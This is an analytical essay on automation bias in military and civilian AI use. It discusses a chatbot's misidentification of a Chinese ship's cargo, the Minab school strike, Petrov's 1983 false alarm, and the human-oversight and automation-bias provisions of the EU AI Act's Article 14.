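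The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN attributed the misidentification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led us to board China ship* (2026) attributed it to the analyst. Both attributions may be fair, because the analyst put the chatbot's claim into an official report.

The Chinese state newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times) was more sceptical. Its article *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) repeats a suspicion among CNN's sources that the chatbot was a commercial model under another name. It also cites social media users who thought the military was blaming AI for its own weak analysis, since American intelligence had made grave errors long before chatbots, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The newspaper has an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States, but the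 objection has some merit, because a chatbot's claim can lead to an operation only if people believe it.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally take that format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources. If the chatbot expressed any doubt about the cargo, the rewriting could have removed it. American intelligence agencies have standard terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, but these terms are informative only if somebody has estimated the probability.

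The error also came from a tool with no required procedure for its use. CNN reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying their output. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing them to adopt AI faster. In March, Defense One (2026) had already linked Shaw and Nave's findings to the work of military analysts.

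A human check stopped the operation because officials went back to the intelligence behind the report and found no support for the claim about the cargo. Even a careful rereading of the report would probably not have helped. The check came very late, and we cannot tell from one success how many false reports similar checks would miss.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter referred to a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had gone wrong.

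### What is known about Minab

The senators also asked about a US missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) refers to more than 150 deaths.

The best-supported explanation is old data. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the two central failures were an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that did not share data.

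The US military reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale in this war, and the senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on the outdated data. But Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people, not AI. None of these accounts establishes that an AI system selected the school as a target or misidentified it. When Air Force Times wrote about the strike, it was still unclear whether a person had checked the target beforehand.

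Minab is therefore weak evidence about automation bias. A calibrated confidence score might not have helped, because a system with no record of the school could have given a high score that its data justified and still been wrong about the building.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of someone rejecting a machine's high-confidence warning is from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He could not have launched anything himself, but his report would have informed those who could. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

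Petrov had information that the software did not use. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999). He also knew the system was new and did not yet trust it. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, although radar could not have confirmed an attack until the missiles rose above the horizon.

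Some invented figures show how much the small number of missiles could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and that 1% of real attacks would start with about five missiles. Suppose also that a fault would produce such an alarm on one night in 1,000. The odds of a real attack, given the alarm, are then

(1/10,000 × 1/100) / (1/1,000) = 1/1,000.

Suppose instead that the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, as it would in 90% of real attacks, and that a fault would produce this on only one night in 100,000. The odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. The software's confidence could be the same in both cases, because it rated each detection and did not assess whether the attack made sense.

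Petrov later put his confidence at about 50-50, much lower than this arithmetic gives, and said it was partly luck that he was on duty. He had a civilian engineering education, unlike colleagues whom the army had trained to follow orders. His story is famous because he was right, and an officer with equally good reasons who dismissed a real attack would be remembered very differently. The case therefore doesn't show that people should generally trust their instincts over an alarm.

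The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had less time than Petrov and had learned to trust their equipment. The officials who examined the intelligence on the Chinese ship were closer to Petrov's position, because they had time and another source to consult. Petrov's kind of judgement may also need practice. Defense One quotes a warning that experienced analysts may lose the incentive to use the intuitive strategies that help them spot rare exceptions.

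### The duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

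Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to the chatbot in the ship case, even in Europe.

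Nobody can yet measure the article's effects, but there is evidence on the methods it relies on. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are largely unable to do the oversight expected of them. It also warns that the promise of oversight can make it easier for governments to justify using faulty systems.

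Knowing that AI can be wrong seems to be a weak safeguard against its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without the errors. The study had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the effect was still large.

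The evidence for accountability is stronger. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which people relied less on automated aids when they had to answer for their accuracy. In Marcoccia and colleagues' own study, payments had a similar but modest effect. Article 14 does not itself create such incentives. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the article places the duty mainly on the companies that supply AI systems, although over-reliance also depends on the workplace where people use them.

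The article's most specific safeguard applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This can work well if each person compares the original images. If both see only a name and a high confidence score, they are likely to make the same mistake, as the Patriot operators did when two batteries reported the same false missile.
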